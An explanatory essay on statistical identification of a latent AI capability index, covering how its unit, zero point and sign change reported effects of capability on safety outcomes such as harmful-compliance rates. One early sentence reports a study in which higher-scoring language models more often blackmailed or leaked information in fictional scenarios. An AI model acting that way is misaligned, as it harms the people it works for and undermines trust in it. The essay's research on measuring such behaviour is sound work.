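# How the scaling of a latent AI capability index affects estimated effects on safety outcomes

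## What a latent capability index is and why its scale is undetermined

A latent capability index is a single number for each AI model, estimated from the model's scores on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks stop separating the best models within a few years or even months. Researchers also can't compare two models directly unless both have been run on the same benchmark. An index addresses these problems by treating capability as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that researchers can't observe but infer from several measurements that depend on it. Ho and colleagues fitted an index to 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, grew out of the same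 work.

Summarizing each model with one number is a simplification, though a fairly good one. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) found that, across 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve of a leaderboard's benchmarks, a single weighted sum of the scores accounts for 79.4% of their total variance. With linear prediction methods, however, three factors predicted a left-out benchmark better than one did, so a single number does lose some information.

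Researchers usually want the index to relate it to something else. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what drives the behaviour of language models, plots a behavioural measure against ECI and finds no strong trend. In *Safety, or Just Capability*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used a simpler composite, the average of standardised scores on two knowledge tests. Across 21 models, this average had a rank correlation of -0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so higher-scoring models tended to behave worse. Outside safety, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, regressed the prices of AI services on an estimated capability score.

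Now suppose that two analysts take the same benchmark scores and the same safety outcome, the rate at which each model complies with harmful requests. One reports that the effect of capability on harmful compliance is -0.3. The other reports -6. Both can be right. The first analyst measures capability in points on a benchmark, call it A, and finds that harmful compliance is 0.3 percentage points lower for each such point. The second measures capability in standard deviations (SDs) across the models studied, and finds that harmful compliance is 6 points lower for each SD. If one SD of capability is worth 20 points on benchmark A, the two findings are the same finding, since 20 × 0.3 = 6. ("Effect" here means a regression coefficient. Whether capability causes the difference is a separate matter.)

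Nothing in the benchmark data favours one of these units over the other.

### The three equations

The simplest version of the index is the linear one-factor model. Write $y_{mj}$ for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$, and $C_m$ for the model's capability:

$$y_{mj} = \nu_j + \lambda_j C_m + \varepsilon_{mj}$$

Score = intercept + loading × capability + error. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how much the score on benchmark $j$ changes when capability rises by one unit. The error is everything else that affects the score. In this model, errors on different benchmarks are unrelated. Psychologists built the model for human test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applies a version with several capabilities to language models and traces earlier uses on samples of 29 and 591 models.

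A straight line cannot be right everywhere, because a score cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Ho and colleagues therefore use a logistic curve:

$$E[y_{mj}] = \sigma\big(a_j (C_m - d_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $d_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which the expected score is 50%, and $a_j$ is its slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same formula for the current ECI and compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

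The logit, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, is the inverse of the logistic function, so the logit of the expected score is $a_j C_m - a_j d_j$, which is linear in capability. The slope $a_j$ corresponds to the loading in the linear model and $-a_j d_j$ to the intercept, so what follows about the scale of $C$ applies to both models.

The third equation connects capability to the safety outcome $S_m$:

$$S_m = \gamma + \beta C_m + u_m$$

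The two analysts disagree about $\beta$ in the equation safety outcome = constant + $\beta$ × capability + error. Equations of this form are common in other fields that work with latent variables. The economist Joachim Freyberger, for example, studies models in which a child's unobserved skill predicts an adult outcome such as earnings.

### A running example

In an invented example, three benchmarks, A, B and C, have loadings of 20, 10 and 5 percentage points per SD of capability. The harmful-compliance rate falls by 6 percentage points per SD of capability and has an SD of 12 points across models. The correlation between capability and harmful compliance is then -6/12 = -0.5, so capability accounts for a quarter of the variance in the rate and the error term $u$ accounts for the rest.

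The two analysts' reports now look like this:

| Quantity | Capability in points on A | Capability in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Loading of A | 1 | 20 |
| Loading of B | 0.5 | 10 |
| Loading of C | 0.25 | 5 |
| SD of capability | 20 | 1 |
| Effect on harmful compliance, $\beta$ | -0.3 | -6 |
| Expected difference in harmful compliance, model 1 SD above average | -6 points | -6 points |
| Correlation of capability with harmful compliance | -0.5 | -0.5 |

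Every row that mentions the unit of capability changes by a factor of 20. The last two rows stay put.

### Unit, zero point and direction

Take any solution of the three equations and replace capability by

$$C'_m = kC_m + s$$

where $k$ is any number except zero and $s$ is any number at all. In the linear model, change the loading to $\lambda'_j = \lambda_j/k$ and the intercept to $\nu'_j = \nu_j - \lambda_j s/k$. The predicted score is then

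$$\nu'_j + \lambda'_j C'_m = \nu_j - \frac{\lambda_j s}{k} + \frac{\lambda_j}{k}(kC_m + s) = \nu_j + \lambda_j C_m$$

which is exactly what it was before. In the logistic model the adjustments are $a'_j = a_j/k$ and $d'_j = kd_j + s$, and again everything cancels:

$$a'_j(C'_m - d'_j) = \frac{a_j}{k}(kC_m + s - kd_j - s) = a_j(C_m - d_j)$$

For example, suppose a model has a capability of 1.5 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2. The expected score is $\sigma(2 \times 0.5) = \sigma(1)$, or 73%. If we multiply capability and difficulty by 10, add 100 to each, and divide the slope by 10, the model's capability becomes 115, the benchmark's difficulty becomes 110, and the slope becomes 0.2. The expected score is $\sigma(0.2 \times 5) = \sigma(1)$, which is still 73%.

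The outcome equation adjusts in the same way, with $\beta' = \beta/k$ and $\gamma' = \gamma - \beta s/k$, so its predictions don't change either. But $\beta$, which is usually the number papers report in their abstracts, does change.

The unit is one of three things about the scale that are undetermined. The index can be multiplied by any positive number $k$, which divides the estimated effect per unit by $k$. For example, converting the index from SDs to points on benchmark A means $k = 20$, so an effect of -6 per SD becomes -0.3 per point.

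The zero point is arbitrary because $s$ can take any value. Changing $s$ doesn't change $\beta$, but it does change the constant, sometimes to an impossible value. Suppose the average model complies with 30% of harmful requests and compliance falls by 6 percentage points per SD of capability. If the average model has a capability of 0, the constant is 30. If the average is set to 100 and the unit is still one SD, the constant is 30 + 6 × 100 = 630. This doesn't mean the fit is wrong, because the constant is now the prediction for a model 100 SDs below average, and no such model exists.

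The direction of the index is undetermined because $k$ can be negative. With $k = -1$, the loadings become -20, -10 and -5, and the effect of the index on harmful compliance becomes +6. Higher values now mean less capability, but the fit is unchanged. Ho and colleagues include this case by allowing any nonzero multiplier. Zhu's factor analysis fixes the direction by orienting each factor so that higher means more capable.

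Percentage differences on a capability index depend on where the scale puts its zero, as they do for temperature. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, notes that warming from 1°C to 11°C is a rise of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin. On the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, which is 15% higher. On the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65, which is 46% higher. The two fits also use different data, but moving the zero point alone would change the percentage. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute ECI values meaningless by themselves.

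### What the data do settle

A statistical model is identified when its parameters have unique estimates. Hunter, Kirkpatrick and Neale (2025) explain in *Show Me Some ID* that when a model is not identified, more than one set of parameter values, and often infinitely many, fit the data identically. They call such sets observationally equivalent. More data will not determine the scale of a capability index. Each new benchmark adds its own loading and intercept, which can offset any rescaling or shift of the index, and the capability of each new AI model is rescaled and shifted along with the rest.

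Quite a lot is settled all the same, and the running example shows how. An analyst who sees only scores can calculate how they move together. Write $\varphi$ for the variance of capability. Since the errors are unrelated, the covariance of two benchmarks is the product of their loadings times $\varphi$, which gives 200 for A and B, 100 for A and C, and 50 for B and C. From these,

$$\lambda_A^2\,\varphi = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(A,B)\,\mathrm{cov}(A,C)}{\mathrm{cov}(B,C)} = \frac{200 \times 100}{50} = 400$$

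So capability contributes a variance of 400 to benchmark A, or an SD of 20 points. The data determine this contribution, but not how it splits into a loading and a variance of capability. A loading of 20 with a variance of 1 fits as well as a loading of 10 with a variance of 4, or a loading of 1 with a variance of 400. The data also determine the ratio of two loadings. A's loading is twice B's, because A's covariance with C is twice B's. Bielby (1986), in *Arbitrary Metrics in Multiple-Indicator Models of Latent Variables*, already treated it as well known that in most models of this kind only the ratios of the loadings are identified.

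Three benchmarks are enough for this calculation if their errors are unrelated. Two benchmarks give only one covariance, which is not enough to determine how much of each benchmark's variance comes from capability without a further assumption.

If the outcome's error is uncorrelated with the benchmark errors, the covariance of harmful compliance with A is $\lambda_A \beta \varphi$, which is -120. Dividing by $\lambda_A^2 \varphi = 400$ gives $\beta/\lambda_A = -0.3$. The data therefore determine this ratio, and it is the same on every scale (in the SD version it is -6/20). The first analyst's coefficient equals the ratio only because that analyst set A's loading to 1.

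Kenny (2012), in *Identification*, a guide to models with latent variables, says the researcher must choose the scale, usually by fixing one loading, a variance or, more rarely, the path between the latent variable and another variable. Using the last method, an analyst could set $\beta$ to -1 and measure capability in points of harmful compliance avoided. The model would fit just as well, but the "effect" would be purely a convention.

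Analysts often give this choice little attention. In *Selecting Scaling Indicators in Structural Equation Models (Sems)*, Bollen, Lilly and Luo report that most software fixes the loading of one measurement by default, and that many analysts simply use the first one listed. The order of the measurements can therefore change a reported coefficient from -0.3 to some other number. AI indices also use different reference measurements. Ho and colleagues assign a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0 to WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, while Zhu's price study assigns those values to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Coefficients per unit of these two indices can't be compared without a conversion.

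### When a restriction is a normalisation

Conditions like these are identification restrictions, which the analyst imposes so that the model has one solution instead of many. Economists often call them normalisations and say they involve no loss of generality. Whether that is true depends on what the analyst wants to know. Freyberger (2020), in *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models*, found no formal definition of "normalisation" in the literature and supplied one.

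Let $\theta$ stand for all the parameters of a model, and let $\Theta_0$ be the set of parameter values that fit the data equally well before anyone imposes a restriction. Let $\Theta_N$ be the set of values that the restriction allows. Finally, let $g(\theta)$ be the quantity of interest, such as a coefficient or a prediction. Write $g[\Theta_0]$ for the collection of all values that $g$ takes across the set $\Theta_0$, and likewise for any other set. The restriction is a normalisation with respect to $g$ if, whatever the true parameter values are,

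$$g[\Theta_0 \cap \Theta_N] = g[\Theta_0]$$

A restriction is harmless for $g$ if the data allow the same values of $g$ with and without it. If imposing the restriction rules out some of those values, that narrowing comes from the restriction, not from the data.

Freyberger illustrates this with the probit model, a standard model of yes-or-no outcomes. The answer is yes when $\beta_1 + \beta_2 X \geq U$, where $X$ is observed and $U$ is an unobserved normal variable with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_U$. The probability of a yes at $X = x$ is

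$$P(Y=1 \mid X=x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta_1 - \mu}{\sigma_U} + \frac{\beta_2}{\sigma_U}\,x\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The data reveal the two fractions and nothing finer. Analysts usually set $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma_U = 1$. Suppose that this gives $\beta_1 = -1$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$. At $x = 4$ the probability of a yes is $\Phi(1)$, about 84%. An analyst who prefers $\sigma_U = 10$ will report $\beta_1 = -10$ and $\beta_2 = 5$, and will get $\Phi(10/10)$, the same 84%. The restriction is a normalisation with respect to the probability, and also with respect to the change in probability as $x$ rises. With respect to $\beta_2$ it is not.

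The capability index works the same way. Without a restriction, $\beta = -6/k$ is consistent with the data in the running example for any nonzero $k$, so $\beta$ could be any number except zero. Setting the variance of capability to 1 and making higher mean more capable leaves only -6. Because this restriction narrows the possible values of $\beta$, it is not a normalisation with respect to $\beta$, though nearly everyone would call it one. It is a normalisation with respect to $\beta/\lambda_A$ and the expected gap in harmful compliance between two given models, which are invariant to the choice of unit, zero point and direction. Gao calls such quantities "normalization-free" and argues that the safest results to report are those stated directly in terms of observable quantities.

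Freyberger's definition also excludes any restriction that none of the equally good solutions satisfies, because such a restriction contradicts the data. Setting A's loading to 1 is allowed, since dividing all three loadings by 20 achieves it. Setting the loadings of both A and B to 1 is not allowed, because no single multiplier turns both 20 and 10 into 1.

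## How each restriction sets the unit of the effect

An analyst can fix the scale of a capability index through a single loading, the variance, the average loading, an anchor benchmark or a pair of anchor models. Each restriction sets $k$ in $C' = kC + s$, and some also set $s$. If $C$ is capability in SDs, then $k$ is the number of index units in one SD, and the effect per index unit is $\beta' = \beta/k$. In the running example $\beta$ is -6, so the coefficient under any restriction is $-6/k$.

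The model fits the benchmark scores equally well for every $k$. *Scaling the Variance of a Latent Variable While Assuring Constancy* (Schweizer, Troche and DiStefano, 2019) proves this for factor models in general.

If AI model Q is 2 SDs more capable than AI model P, the predicted rate of harmful compliance is 12 percentage points lower for Q.

### Fixed loading

A fixed-loading restriction sets the loading of one benchmark, the marker, to 1. Changing the scale turns a loading of $\lambda_j$ into $\lambda_j/k$, which equals 1 when $k = \lambda_j$. So with benchmark $j$ as the marker,

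$$\beta' = \frac{\beta}{\lambda_j}$$

This gives -6/20 = -0.3 with A as the marker, -6/10 = -0.6 with B, and -6/5 = -1.2 with C. The benchmark with the smallest loading produces the largest coefficient in absolute value, because one point on C corresponds to 1/5 of an SD of capability and one point on A to 1/20.

"Per point on A" is shorthand. The unit is the difference in capability that raises the expected score on A by one point. If a model gains a point on A by luck, its predicted harmful compliance doesn't change. The unit also depends on how people report the marker's scores. If they give A's scores as fractions between 0 and 1, its loading is 0.2 and the coefficient is -30. One unit now covers the whole range of A, or 5 SDs of capability. (A marker with a negative loading would reverse the sign of the coefficient too.)

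This restriction also affects the other numbers in the output. Klößner and Klopp (2018) explain in *Explaining Constraint Interaction* that under it, each reported loading estimates a ratio, the measurement's loading divided by the marker's. In one of their examples, a latent variable has two measurements, the first of which is the marker. The second has a reported loading of 0.625, which means it loads 0.625 times as strongly as the first. The latent variable's reported variance, 11.52, is its variance multiplied by the square of the marker's loading. Likewise, in the running example, the variance of capability is 400 with A as the marker and 25 with C, though the AI models are the same.

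Klopp and Klößner (2023) write in *Scaling Metric Measurement Invariance Models* that textbooks usually suggest using the measurement that best represents the latent variable as the marker. That advice is hard to apply to general capability, since people disagree about which benchmark represents it best. Choosing a benchmark whose points readers already understand at least makes the effect easier to interpret.

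### Fixed variance

The fixed-variance restriction sets the variance of capability to 1, so the effect is per SD. In the running example $k = 1$ and the coefficient is -6. To get there from any other version of the index, multiply the coefficient by the SD of capability on that version:

$$\beta_{\text{per SD}} = \beta' \times \mathrm{SD}(C')$$

With A as the marker, this is -0.3 × 20, with B it is -0.6 × 10, and with C it is -1.2 × 5.

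*Premature conclusions about the signal-to-noise ratio in structural equation modeling research* (Schuberth, Schamberger and colleagues, 2023) uses real data, 88 observations of exam marks, to estimate how ability in closed-book exams depends on ability in open-book exams. Both abilities are latent, so both need a unit. With open-book ability in SDs and closed-book ability in marks on one closed-book exam, the effect is 10.019. One open-book exam has a loading of 9.834 marks per SD, and making it the marker for open-book ability changes the effect to 10.019/9.834 = 1.019. If both abilities are in SDs, the effect is 10.019/12.253 = 0.818, where 12.253 is the loading of the closed-book exam used as the marker in the first estimate.

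Under this restriction, according to Klößner and Klopp, each loading estimates the underlying loading multiplied by the SD of the latent variable. In their example, the loading of the first measurement rises from 1 to 3.394, the square root of the latent variable's variance of 11.52. Likewise, $\beta$ becomes an effect multiplied by an SD.

That SD depends on which models are in the study. Suppose a second team studies a set that includes older and smaller models, and capability in this set has an SD of 30 points on A instead of 20. Harmful compliance still falls by 0.3 percentage points for each point on A, but the second team reports an effect of -0.3 × 30 = -9 percentage points per SD, where the first reported -6. The relation is identical and only the SD is larger, but a reader who compared the two papers might conclude that capability matters more in the second set of models.

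This can also happen within one project. If an index covers every major release, a few very strong new models could raise the SD from 20 to 22 points on A. The effect would then change from -6 to -6.6 per SD, with no change in how capability relates to harmful compliance.

One remedy is to use the SD of one set of models for every set. Klopp and Klößner describe this as the reference-group method. The analyst sets the variance to 1 in one group and estimates it in the others. In the example, the variance in the second set would be 1.5² = 2.25, and the effect in both sets would be -6 per SD of the first set. Schweizer and colleagues mention a similar practice in studies that follow people over time, where researchers set the variance to 1 at the first measurement and use it as a baseline. An index of AI models could likewise set the variance to 1 for models released in a base year. The method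 requires each benchmark to have the same loading in every set of models, because equal loadings keep the unit the same across sets.

### Average loading

An average-loading restriction sets the mean of the loadings to 1. Writing $\bar\lambda$ for the mean loading when capability is in SDs, $k = \bar\lambda$ and

$$\beta' = \frac{\beta}{\bar\lambda}$$

The mean of 20, 10 and 5 is 11.67, so the coefficient is -6/11.67, or about -0.51. The loadings of A, B and C become 1.71, 0.86 and 0.43, which add up to 3. A one-unit increase in capability now raises the average expected score on the three benchmarks by one point.

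Todd Little, David Slegers and Noel Card proposed this restriction in 2006 and called it "non-arbitrary" in their paper's title. *Scaling and identifying latent variables*, an online tutorial that reproduces their analysis, gives their two conditions, which are that the loadings add up to the number of measurements and the intercepts add up to zero. The second condition sets the zero point. If an average AI model scores 60%, 40% and 20% on A, B and C, its capability is 40, the average of its three scores.

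Under a fixed-loading restriction, the coefficient could be -0.3, -0.6 or -1.2, depending on which benchmark the analyst picks. Restricting the average loading instead treats all three benchmarks alike, so two analysts with the same benchmarks get the same coefficient, -0.51, whatever order they list them in.

But the average depends on which benchmarks are included and on their units. Without C, the mean loading is 15 and the coefficient is -0.4. With ten more benchmarks like C, the mean loading is 6.54 and the coefficient is -0.92. If B's developers start scoring it out of 1,000 instead of 100, its loading rises from 10 to 100, the mean loading rises to 41.67, and the coefficient shrinks from -0.51 to -0.14, although no AI model's capability has changed. Klößner and Klopp's rule for average loading makes this dependence explicit, since a loading estimates how strongly a measurement loads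 *relative to the average measurement*. In their example, the first measurement's loading of 1.231 means that it loads 23% more strongly than the average of the two measurements.

This hardly matters for the data used by Little, Slegers and Card, who measured positive and negative feelings in 759 pupils in two school grades, with three measurements of each. Within each grade, the SDs of the three measurements of a feeling differ by less than 10%, so a unit based on their average is a sensible compromise. AI benchmarks are rarely so alike. Some are scored in percentages, others in ratings, money earned or the length of tasks that a model can complete, so averaging loadings across them produces a unit with no clear meaning.

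Analysts can avoid mixing units by first dividing each benchmark's scores by their SD. The unit then depends on the spread of scores among the models studied, which is also the weakness of fixing the variance. The method removes the choice of a marker, but "non-arbitrary" is too strong a description for an index whose list of benchmarks keeps changing.

### Anchor benchmark

In the logistic model, an analyst can fix both the slope and the difficulty of one benchmark, as Ho and colleagues do with WinoGrande. The slope sets the unit and the difficulty sets the zero point. If the anchor has slope $a$ and difficulty $d$ when capability is in SDs, and the analyst wants it to have slope $a^*$ and difficulty $d^*$, then

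$$k = \frac{a}{a^*}, \qquad s = d^* - kd, \qquad \beta' = \beta\,\frac{a^*}{a}$$

Suppose A has a slope of 0.8 in the logistic version of the running example. A logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, where it rises by a quarter of its slope per unit. A slope of 0.8 therefore means a rise of 20 percentage points per SD for models that score around 50%, the same as A's loading in the linear version. Setting A's slope to 1 gives $k = 0.8$ and an effect of -6/0.8 = -7.5.

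One unit on this index is 1.25 SDs of capability, enough to raise a model's expected score on A from 50% to 73%. Anchoring the index to a benchmark with a flatter slope makes the unit larger. If B has a slope of 0.4 and is the anchor instead, one unit is 2.5 SDs and the effect is -15. The analyst can also fix the anchor's slope at a value other than 1. Fixing A's slope at 0.1 shrinks the unit from 1.25 SDs to 0.125, and the effect becomes -0.75.

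The anchor's difficulty affects only the constant, not $\beta$. Suppose A's difficulty is 0.5 SDs above the average model, and the average model complies with 30% of harmful requests. If the analyst sets A's slope to 1 and its difficulty to 0, the average model gets an index value of -0.4. The constant becomes 27, the predicted compliance rate of a model expected to score 50% on A.

### Anchor models

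The last method pins two named AI models to chosen index values. If their capabilities in SDs are $C_1$ and $C_2$, and the analyst assigns them the values $v_1$ and $v_2$, then

$$k = \frac{v_2 - v_1}{C_2 - C_1}, \qquad s = v_1 - kC_1, \qquad \beta' = \beta\,\frac{C_2 - C_1}{v_2 - v_1}$$

The numerator of the last formula, $\beta(C_2 - C_1)$, is the predicted difference in the safety outcome between the two anchor models. The coefficient is this difference divided by the number of index points the analyst put between the two models.

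If the analyst sets P to 100 and Q to 120, the 2 SDs between them equal 20 points, so an SD is 10 points. The predicted difference between P and Q is -12 percentage points, so the effect is -12/20 = -0.6 percentage points per index point. If the analyst instead sets R to 100 and T to 120, and T is only 0.5 SDs more capable than R, an SD is 40 points. The predicted difference between R and T is -3 percentage points, so the effect is -3/20 = -0.15 percentage points per index point. A point on the first index is four times as large as a point on the second, which a reader could easily miss because both indices have a pair of models at 100 and 120.

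A close pair of anchor models also makes the unit less reliable, because their capabilities are estimated. An error of 0.1 SDs in the estimated gap changes the coefficient by 20% if the anchors are R and T, but by 5% if they are P and Q.

### The converted effects

Here are all the restrictions applied to the running example:

| What the analyst fixes | Index units per SD, $k$ | Effect per index unit, $\beta/k$ | Index units between P and Q | Predicted difference in harmful compliance, Q minus P |
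|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading of A at 1 | $\lambda_A$ = 20 | -0.3 | 40 | -12 points |
| Loading of B at 1 | $\lambda_B$ = 10 | -0.6 | 20 | -12 points |
| Loading of C at 1 | $\lambda_C$ = 5 | -1.2 | 10 | -12 points |
| Variance of capability at 1 | 1 | -6 | 2 | -12 points |
| Mean loading at 1 | $\bar\lambda$ = 11.67 | -0.51 | 23.33 | -12 points |
| Slope of A at 1, as anchor benchmark | $a$ = 0.8 | -7.5 | 1.6 | -12 points |
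| P and Q at 20 points apart | 20/2 = 10 | -0.6 | 20 | -12 points |
| R and T at 20 points apart | 20/0.5 = 40 | -0.15 | 80 | -12 points |

The largest coefficient is 50 times the smallest. Two of the methods give the same coefficient, -0.6, but only because B's loading happens to be 10 and the scale anchored by models P and Q also has 10 points per SD.

To convert a published coefficient, a reader needs $k$ for both versions of the index, or the distance between the same two models on each. P and Q are 40 units apart when A is the marker and 80 apart when R and T are the anchors, so an effect of -0.3 on the first index is -0.3 × 40/80 = -0.15 on the second. This conversion is exact only if both versions come from the same fit. Two indices built from different benchmarks will usually give different relative distances between models, so no single multiplier can convert one into the other.

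If the safety outcome is also a latent index, its unit affects the coefficient too. Lai (2022), in *Scaling and Standard Errors in SEM*, fits a model of this kind to 75 observations from a well-known dataset on industrialisation and democracy. The effect of industrialisation on democracy is 1.067 with average loading, 1.439 with the first measurement of each variable as its marker, and 0.460 with both variables in SDs. The second figure is the first multiplied by the loading of democracy's marker (0.809) and divided by the loading of industrialisation's marker (0.600). The coefficient would depend on both units in the same way in a study that combined several tests of harmful behaviour into one latent score and related it to capability. Klopp and Klößner, in *The Impact of Scaling Methods on the Properties and Interpretation*, give a general framework for converting results between scalings.

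Once researchers have fixed the scale of a latent variable, they can interpret its coefficients in terms of that scale, even though a different scale would change the coefficients. Bielby thought that arbitrary markers could undermine this interpretation. According to Sobel and Arminger's (1986) reply, *Platonic and Operational True Scores in Covariance Structure Analysis*, he concluded that "explicit calibration of measurements" matters as much in sociology as in the physical sciences. More recently, Ke-Hai Yuan and Yongfei Fang called the parameter values in latent variable models artificial. Schuberth and colleagues disagree, because the metre is also an arbitrary unit and nobody thinks this makes lengths artificial.

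The comparison with the metre is fair as long as other people can reproduce the unit. They can if it is defined by a public benchmark, or by two public models whose scores are available. A unit of "one SD among the models we studied" is harder to reproduce, like a unit of length defined by the spread of heights in one room. The coefficient is still meaningful, but only to readers who know which models were studied.

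### Quantities that don't depend on the restriction

Some results are the same under every restriction, and an analyst can report them alongside the coefficient or instead of it. The most concrete is the *predicted difference between named models*, which is -12 points for P and Q throughout the table. Rescaling multiplies the distance between two models by $k$ and divides the effect by $k$:

$$\beta'(C'_Q - C'_P) = \frac{\beta}{k} \times k(C_Q - C_P) = \beta(C_Q - C_P)$$

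The shift $s$ also drops out, because it moves both models equally. These models need not be the ones that set the scale. Readers who have used both models will have some idea of how much they differ in capability.

*Ratios of two effects measured on the same index* are also invariant. Suppose the rate of hallucination (confident false statements) falls by 4 percentage points per SD of capability, while harmful compliance falls by 6. The ratio is 1.5. With A as the marker, the effects are -0.2 and -0.3, and the ratio is still 1.5. An analyst can say that harmful compliance falls one and a half times as fast as hallucination without mentioning the unit of capability. But both effects must come from the same version of the index. Dividing the second team's -9 per SD by the first team's -4 would give 2.25, which is not a valid ratio because the two SDs are different.

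Finally, there are *effects standardised in the same population*, where both capability and the outcome are in SDs:

$$\beta_{\text{std}} = \beta' \times \frac{\mathrm{SD}(C')}{\mathrm{SD}(S)}$$

In the running example, this is -6 × 1/12, or -0.3 × 20/12 with A as the marker. Both equal the correlation of -0.5 because there is only one predictor.

The standardised effect depends on which models are in the study, but not on the restriction. In the first team's set, capability accounts for 36 of the 144 units of variance in harmful compliance, and other influences account for 108. In the second team's set, capability accounts for 9² = 81 units. If other influences still account for 108, the total variance is 189 and the SD of harmful compliance is 13.7 points. The standardised effect is then -9/13.7, or about -0.65, although harmful compliance falls by 0.3 percentage points per point on A in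 both sets.

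## Where the sign of the effect comes from

Reversing the signs of the capability index and all its loadings changes the estimated effect on harmful compliance, $\beta$, from -6 to +6 without changing the fit. Statisticians call this reflection. The sign of $\beta$ is therefore uninformative until the analyst states whether higher index values mean more or less capability.

The data do determine the sign of the effect relative to a benchmark. Reflecting the index doesn't change the covariance of -120 between harmful compliance and benchmark A, because that covariance is calculated only from observed scores. Models that score higher on A tend to comply with fewer harmful requests.

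### Negative and near-zero markers

An analyst can reverse an index by accident. Suppose the study also includes benchmark D, the percentage of words that a model gets wrong when it transcribes speech. Lower is better on D, and its loading is -4. With D as the marker, the effect on harmful compliance is

$$\beta' = \frac{-6}{-4} = +1.5$$

The index now measures incapability, so a reader who takes it to measure capability would wrongly conclude that more capable models are more compliant with harmful requests. The loadings of A, B and C have become -5, -2.5 and -1.25, and model Q, which is 2 SDs more capable than model P, is 8 units lower on the index. Q's predicted compliance is still 12 percentage points lower than P's (1.5 × (-8) = -12). Rescoring D as the percentage of words that a model gets right would make its loading +4 and the coefficient -1.5.

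A marker with a loading near zero causes worse trouble, because rescoring doesn't help. Take a saturated benchmark, E, on which every model scores between 97% and 99%. If its loading is 0.1 points per SD, the effect with E as the marker is -6/0.1 = -60. One unit of the index is then 10 SDs of capability, probably more than the gap between any two models in the study. This would be merely awkward if the analyst knew the loading exactly. But in a study of 20 or so models, the standard error of the loading could easily be 0.15, and small errors in the loading produce enormous changes in the coefficient:

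| Estimated loading of E | Effect on harmful compliance with E as the marker |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | -24 |
| 0.1 | -60 |
| 0.02 | -300 |
| -0.02 | +300 |
| -0.2 | +30 |

With normally distributed errors, the estimated loading would be negative in about a quarter of samples, which would make the coefficient positive. Loadings within two standard errors of the estimate run from -0.2 to 0.4. They imply effects below -15 or above +30, but none in between, including zero. *Normalization in Econometrics* (Hamilton, Waggoner and Zha, 2007) warns that a poor normalisation can split confidence intervals into separate pieces and give a very misleading picture of the uncertainty.

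Gao traces the problem to dividing by a coefficient that might be zero. Loadings of 0.02 and -0.02 are almost the same, but dividing by them gives results that are far apart and have opposite signs. In models of yes-or-no choices, Gao shows that fixing the length of the coefficient vector, instead of one coefficient, avoids the problem. For a capability index, fixing the variance also avoids dividing by any single loading, but it doesn't determine whether higher values mean more or less capability.

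Chen, Miočević and Falk (2025), in *Evaluating approaches for the handling of sign reflection*, tested weak markers on simulated data. They generated 500 datasets for each combination of conditions, using a model with three latent variables and four measurements of each. In the hardest condition, there were 100 observations, half the measurements were poor, and the marker was one of the poor ones, with only 9% of its variance explained by its latent variable. Fixing this marker's loading to 1 underestimated its standardized loading by 40% on average. With 200 observations, the underestimate was still 26%. AI studies are often no larger than this. For example, Zhu's factor analysis of leaderboard scores used 96 model configurations. However, most AI benchmarks have much stronger loadings, so an analyst can usually avoid the problem by choosing a different marker.

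That remedy fails if nearly all the loadings are close to zero, when the data barely determine the model. *Weak Identification in Low-Dimensional Factor Models with One or Two Factors* (2022) develops confidence intervals for this case.

### Fixing the direction

Political scientists have thought hard about the direction of the scale because they use the same kind of model on data with no right answers. They estimate "ideal points", the positions of legislators or judges on a left-right scale, from their votes. In *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005) fit a logistic model with a slope and a difficulty for each case to the votes of 29 US Supreme Court justices. They point out that a correct answer in an ability test clearly corresponds to a higher score, so it is reasonable to require the average slope to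 be positive. A table of votes, however, does not show which end of the scale is conservative.

AI benchmarks resemble ability tests, so a person can usually tell which direction of the index means more capability, but software needs a rule. Merkle, Ariyo and colleagues (2023), in *Opaque prior distributions in Bayesian latent variable models*, describe how programs steer estimates towards positive loadings, for example by starting the search from positive values or by fixing the marker's loading to +1 and almost never to -1. When they simulated 1,000 observations from a model in which every loading was -1, the program returned loadings close to +1. This solution is legitimate because it fits equally well, but it would surprise an analyst who expected the original signs.

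Some analysts go further and require every slope to be positive, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has a prior that favours positive slopes. A strict requirement settles the direction but can hide mistakes. If someone forgets that lower is better on D, a free estimate of its slope will be negative and reveal the error, while a forced positive slope will be near zero and make D look uninformative. Bafumi and colleagues left the slopes free for a similar reason. Fewer than 5% of the Supreme Court cases had negative slopes, and these were probably cases coded in the wrong direction or cases in which the usual coalitions had switched sides. Merkle and colleagues also object to forcing all the loadings to be positive, because one sign restriction is enough when the variance is fixed.

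The analyst can apply that one restriction to a benchmark whose direction is not in dispute, such as A, or impose it through anchor models. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, suggest placing two legislators at opposite ends of the scale, for example Kennedy at -1 and Helms at +1, which fixes the unit, the zero point and the direction. The analyst has to put the anchors in the right order. If the analyst sets P at 120 and Q at 100, although Q is more capable, then $k$ is -10 and the effect on harmful compliance is +0.6.

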